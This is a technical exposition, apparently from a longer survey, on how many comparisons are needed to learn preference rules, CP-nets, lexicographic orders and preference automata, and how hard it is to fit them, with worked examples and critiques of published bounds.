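
The 12 comparisons in the table give four rules: ?1? ≻ ?0?, 10? ≻ 01?, 1?? ≻ 0?? and 11? ≻ 00?. The first two are the original theory. The other two are redundant because they follow by transitivity, but the procedure has no step that removes them. It can also produce rules that overlap needlessly, depending on the order it takes the features in. Sachdev suggests a way to order the features that avoids this.

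The procedure can also make mistakes, despite Sachdev's claim that its output is always accurate. Suppose the flats have a fourth feature, a garden, and the person prefers a garden only in flats with one or two of the other three features. Starting from Q, the procedure may find that the preference still holds if the flat is also central, or if it also has a balcony. It then inserts both wildcards without checking QCB, where the preference does not hold. Whatever order it takes the features in, it ends up with rules that favour a garden in all eight types of flat. Recording every comparison that a merged rule covers would prevent the mistake.

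The running time is a more basic limitation. It grows like N|E|², where N is the number of features and |E| is the number of comparisons in the theory's meaning. Even the single rule "quiet ≻ not quiet" entails 2^(N−1) comparisons. With 20 features, that is 524,288 comparisons and about 5.5 trillion steps. Sachdev therefore turns to approximate learning.

### Learning one rule from examples

If the theory consists of a single rule p ≻ q, every comparison x ≻ y that it entails has p true in x and q true in y. The learner can therefore find the two conjunctions separately, using a standard algorithm for learning a conjunction:

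1. Start with two lists, one for each side of the rule, that both contain every feature and its negation.
2. For each comparison x ≻ y, delete from the left list every literal that is false in x, and from the right list every literal that is false in y.
3. Return the rule whose sides are the conjunctions of the remaining literals.

Suppose the true rule is "quiet ≻ central".

| Comparison seen | Left list | Right list |
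|---|---|---|
| None | all six literals | all six literals |
| Q ≻ C | quiet, not central, no balcony | not quiet, central, no balcony |
| QB ≻ CB | quiet, not central | not quiet, central |

The final rule, "quiet and not central ≻ not quiet and central", entails exactly the same comparisons as the true one.

Each side of a rule can contain a feature, contain its negation or leave it out, so there are 3^N possible conjunctions for each side and 3^(2N) possible rules. Sachdev writes n for 2N, the number of feature values in a pair of outcomes. The finite-class bound then gives

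m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 250 comparisons. The algorithm handles each one in time proportional to n, so Sachdev concludes that single-rule theories are PAC learnable.

This conclusion needs a qualification because the algorithm uses only positive examples, which are pairs that the rule orders, with the preferred outcome listed first. A classifier that always answered 1 would never be wrong on these pairs, but a useful learner must also avoid predicting preferences where the person has none. The algorithm avoids this error when both sides of the true rule mention the same features, or when each side has only one literal. In these cases, any extra literals left in the lists can only make the learned rule too narrow.

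The algorithm can get other rules wrong. If the true rule is "quiet ≻ central and balcony", the examples are Q ≻ CB, QC ≻ CB and QB ≻ CB. The algorithm returns "quiet ≻ not quiet and central and balcony", which also entails QCB ≻ CB. The true rule leaves this pair uncompared, because QCB satisfies both sides of the rule. If half of the test pairs are like this one, the algorithm is wrong half the time, however many positive examples it is given.

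Positive examples can also be rare. With ten features, "quiet ≻ central" orders 256 of the 523,776 pairs, or about one in 2,000. A learner given pairs drawn uniformly at random would need about half a million to collect 250 positive examples. Under that distribution, however, it could always predict "no preference" with an error of less than 0.05 per cent.

### Theories with any number of rules

A general theory can contain any set of rules. Sachdev counts roughly 3^n rules and therefore 2^(3^n) sets of rules, which turns the finite-class bound into

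m ≥ (1/ε)(3^n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

This is exponential in n, and Sachdev infers that learning arbitrary consistent theories is hard. But the formula gives a sufficient number of comparisons, which does not prove that so many are necessary. For the eight flats, it gives about 5,080 comparisons, although there are only 56 ordered pairs. For ten features, it gives 24 billion. These numbers are so high because the formula counts inconsistent theories and counts theories with the same meaning many times.

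The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and it follows from the definitions. A rule may mention every feature on both sides, and such a rule entails only a single comparison between two complete outcomes. For example, "quiet and not central and no balcony ≻ not quiet and central and balcony" entails only Q ≻ CB. For any strict partial order on the 2^N outcomes, we can write one such rule for each comparison in the order, and the meaning of the resulting theory is exactly that order. Conversely, the meaning of every consistent theory is a transitive relation in which no outcome is preferred to itself, so it is a strict partial order.

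The consistent theories therefore express exactly the strict partial orders on 2^N outcomes, whose VC dimension is a quarter of the square of the number of outcomes:

(2^N)²/4 = 4^(N−1).

For ten features this is 262,144, the same as for partial orders on outcomes known only by name. So describing outcomes by features and writing preferences as rules does not reduce the data needed if there is no limit on how many rules there are or how specific they can be.

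Limiting the number of rules greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. There are at most 3^(nk) theories with k rules over n features, so the finite-class bound becomes (1/ε)(kn ln 3 + ln(1/δ)). Five rules over ten features need only about 1,130 comparisons. But the bound assumes the learner can find five rules that fit the data, and that search may be infeasible. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* proves that learning from comparisons is intractable for CP-networks, a more restricted kind of theory, even under several simplifying assumptions.

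### Learning short rules by asking questions

For larger theories, Sachdev proposes learning a summary made of short rules. These rules cover whether a feature is desirable, such as "central ≻ not central", and trade-offs between two features, such as "quiet ≻ central". Each rule may have a condition of at most k literals. The learner can ask a person about any pair of outcomes, and the person answers that they prefer one or cannot compare them.

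The learner starts with every rule of this form and deletes those that the answers contradict. To test whether a garden is desirable, for instance, it asks about pairs of flats that differ only in the garden. The flats in the first pair have none of the other features, those in the next pairs have one, then two, and so on up to k − 1, and those in the last pair have all of them. If the person prefers the flat with the garden, the learner deletes every rule against gardens whose condition is true in that pair. If the person cannot compare the flats, it deletes the rules both for and against gardens whose condition is true in that pair.

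For fixed k, the number of questions grows polynomially with the number of features. With ten features and conditions of up to three literals, learning takes 3,890 questions. That is less than one per cent of all pairs, but answering them would still take one person many hours.

Sachdev states that this procedure learns a theory with complete accuracy if none of the theory's conditions is longer than k. A small example contradicts this. Suppose k = 2 and the person wants a garden only in flats that are both quiet and central. The learner's queries cover flats with none of the other three features (quiet, central and balcony), with each one alone and with all three. The person prefers to have a garden only in the last case. Three conditions of two literals fit these answers: "quiet and central", "quiet and balcony" and "central and balcony". The learner keeps all three, so it wrongly predicts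 that the person wants a garden in flats that have a balcony and are either quiet or central, but not both. Queries about flats with exactly two of the three features would have exposed the mistake, but the procedure doesn't include them.

Sachdev also estimates the error from leaving out rules with longer conditions. Each additional literal in a condition halves the number of comparisons that a rule entails, so long rules matter less individually. If g(i) is the number of rules with i literals in their condition, the share of comparisons that the summary misses is

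Σ g(i)2^(N−i) for i from k + 1 to N, divided by the same sum for i from 1 to N.

Sachdev evaluates this formula for three patterns of growth and reports an error of about 1/2^k for each. That estimate is correct only if g(i) is constant. The table gives the formula's limiting values as the number of features grows.

| Number of rules with i literals in the condition | Share missed | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
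|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2^k | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Proportional to i | (k + 2)/2^(k+1) | 31.3% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Proportional to i² | ((k + 2)² + 2)/(6 × 2^k) | 56.3% | 26.6% | 6.6% |

A summary with short conditions can therefore miss much of a preference that has many exceptions. The formula also leaves out false predictions like those about gardens, and it counts a comparison twice if two rules entail it.

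Sachdev extends the method to all rules that mention at most k features in total, but excludes one natural kind of rule from the argument about short summaries. These rules express a wish for several features together, as in "quiet and central ≻ not (quiet and central)". For the eight flats, this rule entails six comparisons, since QC is better than Q, C and 0, and QCB is better than QB, CB and B. A wish for a single feature entails only four. In general, a wish for j features together entails 2^N − 2^(N−j) comparisons. This number rises with j, so leaving out the long rules of this kind would discard the ones that entail the most comparisons.

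A learner that cannot ask questions might still learn short rules from random examples. For each basic statement, such as "garden ≻ no garden", it would have to learn a list of alternative conditions, each with at most k literals. Valiant showed in 1985 that such lists are PAC learnable. Sachdev outlines this approach but does not analyse how the errors in the separate lists add up, or how to make the rules consistent with each other.

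### How the choice of features matters

Theories over a set of features can express every strict partial order on the outcomes those features distinguish. The choice of features determines which outcomes are distinct and which preferences have short theories. If the features omit rent, for example, the learner cannot represent a preference for the cheaper of two flats that are both quiet and central. Answers that depend on rent would also look contradictory, since the person might choose Q over C one day and C over Q the next.

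*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) shows that changing how outcomes are described can change whether a rule is true, even when the change loses no information. For example, someone may prefer to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefer not to otherwise. With the features "raincoat" and "in the rain", neither "raincoat ≻ no raincoat" nor its opposite is true, because each fails in one of the two situations.

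Suppose we describe the same situations by three other features: wearing a raincoat, wearing one while out of the rain, and going without one while out of the rain. Two situations can now differ in the first feature alone only if the person is in the rain, because otherwise another feature would differ too. "Raincoat ≻ no raincoat" then holds unconditionally. Wellman and Doyle suggest that a more fundamental feature, such as being dry, may express the preference better than either description.

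Preference rules can fail to support an inference when some combinations of features don't exist. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, consider five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. The rules "taller is better" and "thinner is better" don't put short and fat last, although they seem to, because that combination differs from each of the others in both height and weight, so no comparison with other things equal applies to it. A learner could connect it to the rest through an imaginary short and trim person, but only if it makes sense to ask about such a person. Doyle and Wellman therefore treat "other things equal" as a separate choice of which outcomes count as equivalent in a given context.

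Even with a good set of features, a single choice doesn't show which features explain it. In *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts*, Obiedkov asks whether someone who picks a strawberry over an apple would also pick a raspberry over a pear, and whether the reason would be a preference for red berries over tree fruit. In the rule language, if two outcomes differ in two of ten features, the rule behind the comparison could have any one of 256 possible conditions, because each of the eight shared features may or may not matter. To learn which shared features belong in the rule, the learner needs comparisons in which they take other values.

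### Preferences over sequences of events

In some problems, the learner has to discover the relevant properties as well as the preferences between them. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, study preferences over sequences of events, such as the possible routes of a robot. In their main example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids, and its supervisor has four kinds of outcome in mind:

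- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other type
- p₂: two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: tulips only
- p₄: nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids

The supervisor likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and cannot compare p₂ with p₃. The robot sees only pairs of sequences and does not know these categories. Each pair comes with an answer that one sequence is better, that both are equally good or that they are not comparable.

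Rahmani and Fu represent such a preference by a preference automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one event at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. Each state has a rank, and the ranks form a partial order. To compare two sequences, one runs the machine on both and compares the ranks of the final states. Sequences with the same rank are equally good. Each rank corresponds to a temporal goal, which is a set of sequences such as p₁.

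Their learning algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the sequences that the answers show to be equally good, directly or through a chain of answers, and order the groups by the strict preferences.
2. Build a tree-shaped automaton with one state for every initial segment of every sequence in the sample. States that correspond to complete sequences in the sample receive the rank of their group.
3. Go through the states, starting with the shortest segments, and try to merge each one with an earlier state. A merge may force further merges, because the same event must always lead from a given state to the same next state. Reject the merge if it would combine two states with different ranks.

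For example, suppose the events are a and b, and the person prefers the sequence aa to the sequence a. The algorithm cannot merge the state for a with the starting state. If it did, event a would lead from the merged state to both the state for a and the state for aa, so those would have to merge too, although their ranks differ. The algorithm may be able to merge the state for aa with the starting state, in which case the machine would track only whether the number of a's is odd or even.

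The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee applies only to samples that Rahmani and Fu call characteristic. Roughly, the sequences in such a sample must use every transition of the true automaton, and the answers must determine the order of the ranks and distinguish any two states that the algorithm might wrongly merge. Given a characteristic sample, the algorithm recovers the smallest automaton that represents the true preference. This is an exact-learning guarantee, not a PAC guarantee, because it doesn't bound the error when the algorithm learns from an arbitrary random sample.

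Rahmani and Fu prove that, for arbitrary samples, deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits the answers is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding a small automaton that accepts one given set of sequences and rejects another. If we declare all the sequences in the first set equally good, all those in the second equally good, and every sequence in the first better than every sequence in the second, a preference automaton that fits these answers solves the original problem.

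They tested the algorithm on the robot bee with simulated answers that contained no errors. They generated ten random samples of each size and compared each sequence with a third or a half of the others. The table shows how many of the ten runs recovered the correct automaton.

| Sequences in the sample | Compared with a third | Compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
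| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 answers, far more than a supervisor could be expected to give. Prediction alone would need much less data. There are fewer than e^71 automata with at most six states and four kinds of event, even counting every possible ranking of the states. By the finite-class bound, about 740 random comparisons are therefore enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. But the bound applies only if the learner finds an automaton of this size that fits all the answers, and the NP-completeness result means that no known method does this efficiently in every case as the number of states grows.

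## Can conditional and lexicographic preferences be learned from random comparisons?

A set of ceteris paribus rules with no limit on its size takes as much data to learn as an arbitrary partial order, so researchers have studied narrower kinds of rule. In a conditional preference network, the preferred value of each feature depends on a few other features. In a lexicographic order, the person compares outcomes on the most important feature and uses the next one only to break a tie. For ten features, a few hundred random comparisons are enough to learn either kind, if each feature in the network depends on at most two others. But the learner also has to find a hypothesis that fits the comparisons, which can be computationally hard, especially if some answers are wrong.

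### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a graph with a node for each feature. An arrow from one feature to another means that the first, called a parent, affects the preference over the second. Each node has a table that gives the feature's preferred value, other things being equal, for every combination of its parents' values. Each row is therefore a conditional ceteris paribus rule.

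*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) uses the example of Susan, whose domestic robot chooses her clothes for evening events. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, whatever else she wears. She prefers a red shirt for a touch of colour if the jacket and trousers match, and a more sober white one if they don't. In the network, the jacket and trousers have no parents, and both are parents of the shirt.

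| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black ≻ white |
| Trousers | none | black ≻ white |
| Shirt | jacket and trousers both black | red ≻ white |
| Shirt | black jacket, white trousers | white ≻ red |
| Shirt | white jacket, black trousers | white ≻ red |
| Shirt | jacket and trousers both white | red ≻ white |

We can read the result of every swap, a comparison between two outcomes that differ in only one feature, directly from the tables. Some other comparisons follow from an improving sequence, which changes one feature at a time, always to the value ranked higher in that feature's table. For example, if we write outfits as jacket–trousers–shirt, Susan prefers black–black–white to white–black–red because changing the second outfit's shirt to white improves it, and then changing its jacket to black improves it again. Her CP-net orders 24 of the 28 pairs of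 outfits. In each of the other four pairs, one outfit has a black jacket and white trousers, and the other has a white jacket and black trousers.

If a CP-net's graph has no cycles, its preferences are consistent. The best outcome is also easy to find by giving each feature its preferred value, parents before children. Susan's best outcome is black–black–red.

Deciding whether one given outcome is better than another can be much harder. An improving sequence may have to change a feature on which the two outcomes agree, and later change it back. Suppose all clothes are black or white, and someone prefers a black jacket, a shirt that contrasts with the jacket and a tie that contrasts with the shirt. This person prefers a black jacket, white shirt and white tie to a white jacket, white shirt and black tie. The second outfit improves with each change on the way to the first: to a black shirt,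 then a white tie, then a black jacket and finally a white shirt. The shirt is white in both outfits, but it has to change because a white tie is better than a black one only with a black shirt.

With many features, a program may have to search a huge number of such detours. Koriche and Zanuttini note that the problem is NP-hard in general, even for CP-nets without cycles. For a swap, the program only has to look up one row of a table, so much of the theory assumes that all examples are swaps. Swaps may also be easier for people to answer. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) point out that a shopper may struggle to choose between two laptops that each have a nice feature the other lacks, but not between two that differ in a single feature.

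### How many swaps are enough

Alanazi and colleagues calculated the VC dimension of CP-nets on swaps, assuming the graph has no cycles and every table is complete. For the lower bound, we choose one swap for each row of the tables. We can fill in each row independently, so the class shatters these swaps, and the VC dimension is at least the largest possible number of rows.

To get as many rows as possible, we put the features in a sequence and give each one as many parents as allowed from those before it. With at most two parents, the first feature has one row, the second has two and every later one has four. For ten features, that makes 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 rows. In general, with at most k parents, the number is

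(N − k)2^k + 2^k − 1.

Without a limit on parents, the number of rows is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1. The VC dimension cannot exceed this number, because any larger set of swaps contains a cycle and so cannot be shattered, as with rankings.

| Parents per feature, at most | VC dimension, 10 features | VC dimension, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | at least 19 | at least 39 |
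| 2 | at least 35 | at least 75 |
| 3 | at least 63 | at least 143 |
| No limit | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

The values in the last row are the same as for arbitrary rankings of the outcomes, so describing a preference by a CP-net reduces the data needed only if each feature has few parents.

Counting CP-nets gives an upper bound on the VC dimension for the intermediate cases. With ten features and at most two parents, there are 380 ways in which the preferred value of a feature can depend on the other nine. There are therefore at most 380¹⁰ CP-nets, and the VC dimension is between 35 and 85. The finite-class bound shows that about 620 comparisons are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

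An earlier lower bound by Koriche and Zanuttini is too high when features can have many parents. For ten features with up to nine parents each, their formula gives 2,465, more than twice the true value of 1,023. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the error seems to come from assuming that more features can have the maximum number of parents than is possible without cycles.

Random pairs are rarely swaps. With ten binary features, 5,120 of the 523,776 possible pairs are swaps, or about 1 per cent. A learner that used only swaps would need more than 60,000 uniformly random pairs to collect 620 swaps.

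### Fitting a CP-net to other comparisons

The finite-class bound does not require swaps, so about 620 random pairs of any kind would be enough if the learner could find a CP-net that agrees with all the answers. But Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou proved in 2009 that finding one is NP-hard, even if each feature has at most two parents and the outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features. Alanazi and colleagues explain that these CP-nets are therefore not efficiently PAC learnable from arbitrary comparisons, under the usual complexity assumptions.

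This result applies only to learners that must return a CP-net. The proof does not rule out an efficient learner that predicts answers with some other kind of rule. There is a well-known precedent in learning logical formulas. It is NP-hard to find three conjunctions such that every positive example satisfies at least one of them and no negative example satisfies any, but a learner can efficiently predict the same labels with a longer formula of a different form.

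Dimopoulos and colleagues avoided the difficulty by restricting the examples to comparisons that the true CP-net transparently entails. A comparison is transparent if, for each feature on which the two outcomes differ, the feature's table ranks the better outcome's value higher given the parents' values in at least one of the two outcomes.

This condition guarantees an improving sequence that changes each differing feature exactly once. We build the sequence by adding the features one by one, parents before children. If the table supports changing a feature in the context of the worse outcome, we put that feature at the start of the sequence, before any of its parents change. Otherwise, we put it at the end, after all of them have changed.

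Of the 24 pairs of outfits that Susan's CP-net orders, 23 are transparent. The exception is her preference for black–black–white over white–white–red. The better outfit has a white shirt, but in her table a red one is better both when the jacket and trousers are black and when they are white. The improving sequence has to pass through an outfit whose jacket and trousers differ in colour, where a white shirt is better.

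### Filling a table from four comparisons

If all the comparisons are transparent, the learner can fill in each table separately. Suppose Susan's robot is told that her taste in shirts depends on the jacket and trousers, but not how, and is shown four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it requires of the shirt table | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| white–black–white ≻ white–black–red | White is better with a white jacket and black trousers | The same |
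| white–black–red ≻ white–white–white | Red is better with a white jacket and black trousers, or when both are white | Red is better when both are white |
| black–white–white ≻ white–white–red | White is better with a black jacket and white trousers, or when both are white | White is better with a black jacket and white trousers |
| black–black–red ≻ black–white–white | Red is better when both are black, or with a black jacket and white trousers | Red is better when both are black |

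The four answers determine the whole shirt table. Each answer requires at least one of two statements to be true, so filling the table is a case of 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most two of them. An algorithm can solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the list, but the version with three variables per condition is NP-complete.

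Adding the one comparison that is not transparent would mislead the robot, because it would require white to be better when the jacket and trousers are both black or when they are both white, which contradicts the rest of the table. The robot would then find no solution with these parents, even though Susan's CP-net entails all five comparisons.

A learner that doesn't know the parents can build the network step by step. It starts with a feature whose table it can fill without parents, then repeatedly adds a feature whose table it can fill using at most k of the features already in the network. If a suitable CP-net exists, this procedure never gets stuck, because the first missing feature in the CP-net's sequence has all its parents in the network and can be added. With ten features and k = 2, there are at most 46 sets of parents to try for each feature.

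Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that CP-nets with a fixed limit on the number of parents are efficiently PAC learnable from transparent comparisons. These include all swaps, because the parents have the same values in both outcomes. Ordinary PAC learning allows any distribution of pairs, but this guarantee requires one that never produces a pair the CP-net leaves uncompared or orders only indirectly. Michael and Papageorgiou later tested the algorithm in experiments and found an efficient way to check whether a comparison is transparent.

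### Preferences without conditions

A CP-net in which no feature has parents is called separable. For example, someone might like each of a flat's three features, whatever the other two are. A separable CP-net orders two outcomes only if one has the better value on every feature where they differ. With ten features, it orders 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or 11 per cent.

People can usually answer questions about the other pairs too, and the learner needs a way to interpret these answers. Requiring the CP-net to entail every answer makes fitting easy, but often no CP-net meets the requirement. If the flat-hunter prefers QC to B, for instance, the learner would have to infer that the flat-hunter likes quiet and central flats and dislikes balconies. It could then find no CP-net if the flat-hunter also preferred B to 0.

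Lang and Mengin (2009) studied a weaker requirement, under which at least one of the differing features must favour the preferred outcome. The choice of QC over B then implies only that the person likes quiet flats, likes central ones, or dislikes balconies. This is compatible with preferring B to 0, but it makes fitting harder because each answer is now a condition with one alternative per differing feature. With three or more alternatives, the problem is as hard as 3-SAT. In *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues use Lang and Mengin's proof that this problem is NP-complete to show that a related problem, described below, is also hard.

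### Lexicographic orders

A lexicographic order compares every pair of alternatives. As in the earlier count for three features, N yes-or-no features have N! possible orders of importance and 2^N choices of preferred values, so there are at most N! × 2^N lexicographic orders. For ten features, this is about 3.7 billion, which limits the VC dimension to 31.

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that the VC dimension of lexicographic orders is exactly N, or 10 in this case. It is at most that of weighted sums, because every lexicographic order is a weighted sum, like the one with weights 4, 2 and 1 for flats. It is at least N, because lexicographic orders shatter the same N pairs that gave the lower bound for weighted sums. By the finite-class bound, about 250 random comparisons of any kind are enough for ten features, and about 590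 for twenty.

If the answers contain no errors, a simple greedy method finds a lexicographic order that fits them:

1. Look for a feature on which the preferred outcomes always have the same value, among the pairs that differ in that feature.
2. Make it the next most important feature, with that value as the preferred one.
3. Remove the pairs that differ in this feature, and repeat with the remaining pairs and features.

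The next table lists four answers from the flat-hunter. It shows whether the preferred flat has each feature, with a dash if both flats are the same in that respect.

| Answer | Quiet | Central | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ≻ QC | no | no | yes |
| CB ≻ Q | no | yes | yes |
| QC ≻ 0 | yes | yes | – |
| QB ≻ QCB | – | no | – |

Only the balcony column is free of contradictions, so having a balcony comes first. This explains the first two answers. In the other two rows, the central column still contains both "yes" and "no", but the quiet column contains only "yes", so quiet comes second. The last answer then shows that the person prefers flats that are not central.

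The greedy method cannot get stuck if some lexicographic order fits all the answers. The most important unused feature in that order is always a valid next choice, because it correctly ranks every remaining pair that differs in it.

Psychologists have proposed a similar method, called take-the-best, as a model of how people make quick judgements. One of their tasks was to say which of two German cities is larger, using nine yes-or-no cues such as whether a city is a state capital. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity, the share of correct answers among the pairs that differ in that cue. It calculates the validities only once, from all the pairs.

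This can lead to errors that the greedy method avoids. In the flats example, having a balcony has a validity of 2/2, not being central 2/4 and being quiet 1/3. Take-the-best would therefore rank not being central above being quiet, and wrongly predict that the person prefers 0 to QC. Schmitt and Martignon proved that the greedy method always finds a perfect order if there is one, whereas take-the-best may not.

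### When some answers are wrong

If no lexicographic order fits all the answers, the learner can look for the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Schmitt and Martignon proved that deciding whether any order makes at most a given number of mistakes is NP-complete, even if the learner knows the preferred value of each feature. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding an order whose number of mistakes is within a constant factor of the minimum. It follows that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can agnostically PAC learn lexicographic orders if it must output a lexicographic order.

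In this situation, the greedy method can get every comparison wrong even when the best order makes just two mistakes, as Schmitt and Martignon showed by constructing sets of N comparisons over N features. If the learner is free to choose the preferred values, it can guarantee getting at least half of the answers right, which is no better than the accuracy expected from tossing a coin. To do this, it takes the features in any order and gives each one the preferred value that agrees with more of the undecided pairs.

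These results describe the worst case, and exact solutions are still possible when there are few features. The number of errors a feature adds depends on which features come before it, but not on their order. A program can therefore check the 1,024 subsets of ten features instead of all 3.6 million orders. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, developed a dynamic programming algorithm that finds a lexicographic order agreeing with as many comparisons as possible. They also tested a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate orders through repeated variation and selection. It came very close to the optimum and predicted new preferences more accurately than a greedy method.

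### Lexicographic trees

An ordinary lexicographic order uses the same ranking of attributes by importance and the same preferred values for all outcomes. Booth and colleagues describe a shopper whose preferences do not fit this pattern. She prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour matters most, and she prefers yellow to black because she doesn't want to take a bland laptop to meetings. Among desktops, having a DVD writer rather than a reader matters more than colour, and she prefers black to yellow.

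A lexicographic preference tree can represent these preferences. Each node contains a feature and its preferred value, and the tree may branch according to the value of that feature. The shopper's tree starts with the type of computer and has one branch for laptops and one for desktops. It gives the following ranking:

| Rank | Type | Colour | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laptop | yellow | writer |
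| 2 | laptop | yellow | reader |
| 3 | laptop | black | writer |
| 4 | laptop | black | reader |
| 5 | desktop | black | writer |
| 6 | desktop | yellow | writer |
| 7 | desktop | black | reader |
| 8 | desktop | yellow | reader |

This flexibility greatly increases the data needed. Booth and colleagues proved that if the preferred value of a feature can depend on all the more important features, the VC dimension is 2^N − 1, even if the order of importance is the same for all outcomes. For ten features that is 1,023, the same as for arbitrary rankings.

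Letting only the order of importance vary has a similar effect. Suppose all the preferred values are fixed, along with the order of the eight most important features out of ten. The last two features can still be ordered differently for each of the 256 combinations of values of those eight. One comparison for each combination gives a set that the class shatters, so the VC dimension is at least 256.

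Booth and colleagues call their result "rather negative", but they don't consider it decisive. Decision trees, a standard kind of classifier, have a VC dimension of the same order and often work well in practice.

Fitting a lexicographic tree is usually easy if the answers contain no errors. The learner applies the greedy method separately in each branch, using only the pairs still undecided there. Whether this works depends on what can vary between branches.

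| Preferred values | One order of importance | Order of importance varies by branch |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Unknown, but the same for all outcomes | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Depend on more important features | polynomial time | polynomial time |

In the NP-complete case, a choice in one branch can cause a contradiction in another. Suppose a shopper prefers a yellow laptop with a writer to one with a reader, whether the latter is black or yellow. Among desktops, they prefer a black one with a reader to a yellow one with a writer, and a black one with a writer to a yellow one with a reader. A tree that prefers black and writers everywhere fits all four answers if the drive is more important for laptops and colour is more important for desktops. But a greedy learner that starts with laptops may put colour first and infer a preference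 for yellow everywhere, which fits both answers about laptops. It then can't fit both answers about desktops. If some answers are wrong, finding the tree with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete in all six cases.

When the answers are free of errors, a conditional tree is easy to fit but may need a very large sample, while a CP-net with at most two parents per feature needs a small sample but can be hard to fit. Booth and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only the top levels of the tree are conditional. With ten features and two conditional levels, there are four branches, each with its own lexicographic order of the other eight features. About 760 random comparisons are then enough by the finite-class bound.

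*Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* also extends the trees by allowing several features to form a group that the person judges as a whole. This makes some trade-offs possible. For example, a person could rank the combinations of quiet, central and balcony in any order and use rent only to break ties. The number of combinations to rank doubles with each yes-or-no feature added to the group, from eight for three features to 1,024 for ten.

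Online shops often record what people chose but not what they rejected. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, study how to learn from such data by finding a tree that ranks past choices as high as possible. They prove an upper bound on the sample size that grows logarithmically with the number of features. If the order of importance is the same for all outcomes, finding the best tree takes polynomial time, although the corresponding problem for noisy comparisons is NP-complete. These results are consistent with those for comparisons because error here depends on how far down the ranking the chosen items are, not on the share of pairs in the wrong order. A tree that ranks a customer's purchases near the top may still predict poorly which of two unpopular products that customer would prefer.

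## How much is gained when the learner chooses the comparisons?

A learner that chooses its own questions can skip pairs whose answers it can already infer. This saves the most comparisons when the learner has to find a ranking exactly. There are 1,024! possible rankings of 1,024 flats. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those that remain, so the learner needs at least log₂(1,024!), or about 8,770, comparisons. Standard sorting methods need only slightly more. If the pairs are instead drawn independently at random, the learner has to see all 1,023 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and it needs about 5.2 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all.

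### Why earlier answers help

Suppose the learner has ranked 1,023 flats and wants to place one more. Binary search compares the new flat with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough, and building the whole list of 1,024 flats this way takes at most 9,217. If pairs are drawn at random instead, the new flat appears in one of every 512 on average, and the answers to all other pairs already follow from the existing ranking by transitivity.

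The saving in comparisons depends on using earlier answers to choose the next pair. A learner that must choose all its pairs in advance can guarantee the full ranking only by asking about every pair.

The gain is smaller if some errors are acceptable. For instance, the learner could rank eight randomly chosen flats, which define nine gaps, and use binary search to place each of the other flats in a gap. This takes about 3,300 comparisons on average. Two flats land in the same gap a fifth of the time, and the learner then has to guess their order, so it gets about 10 per cent of all pairs wrong. The finite-class bound for random pairs was 60,800 comparisons for similar accuracy, about 18 times as many, whereas the ratio for exact ranking is nearly 600.

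### When the answers contain cycles

Binary search can produce a bad order if the answers contain cycles, because a single inconsistent answer puts an outcome in the wrong half of the list. Ailon developed an active algorithm for this case. It looks for an order that contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many answers as the best order does.

Random sampling is poorly suited to this goal when the best order is very good. Suppose the best order of 1,024 flats contradicts only 100 of the 523,776 answers. With ε = 0.1, the learner may contradict at most 110, and a random sample would have to include nearly every pair to detect such a small difference. Ailon's algorithm works as follows:

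1. Sort the outcomes with QuickSort, which picks a random outcome, compares all the others with it, puts the preferred ones above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each group. This takes order n log n questions, and the expected number of contradicted answers is within a constant factor of the minimum.
2. Estimate from a random sample how many answers the current order contradicts. If the group of outcomes is very small, or the order contradicts more than a fraction of about ε² of its pairs, set the group aside as a finished block.
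3. Otherwise, look for single outcomes that would fit clearly better elsewhere in the order, and move them. Samples of comparisons are again enough to estimate the effect of each move.
4. Cut the order at a random point in its middle third, and repeat from step 2 for each part.

This produces a list of blocks, with every outcome in one block ranked above every outcome in the next. Ailon proves that, with constant probability, some order that respects the blocks comes within a factor 1 + ε of the best order. The learner can therefore treat the order between blocks as fixed.

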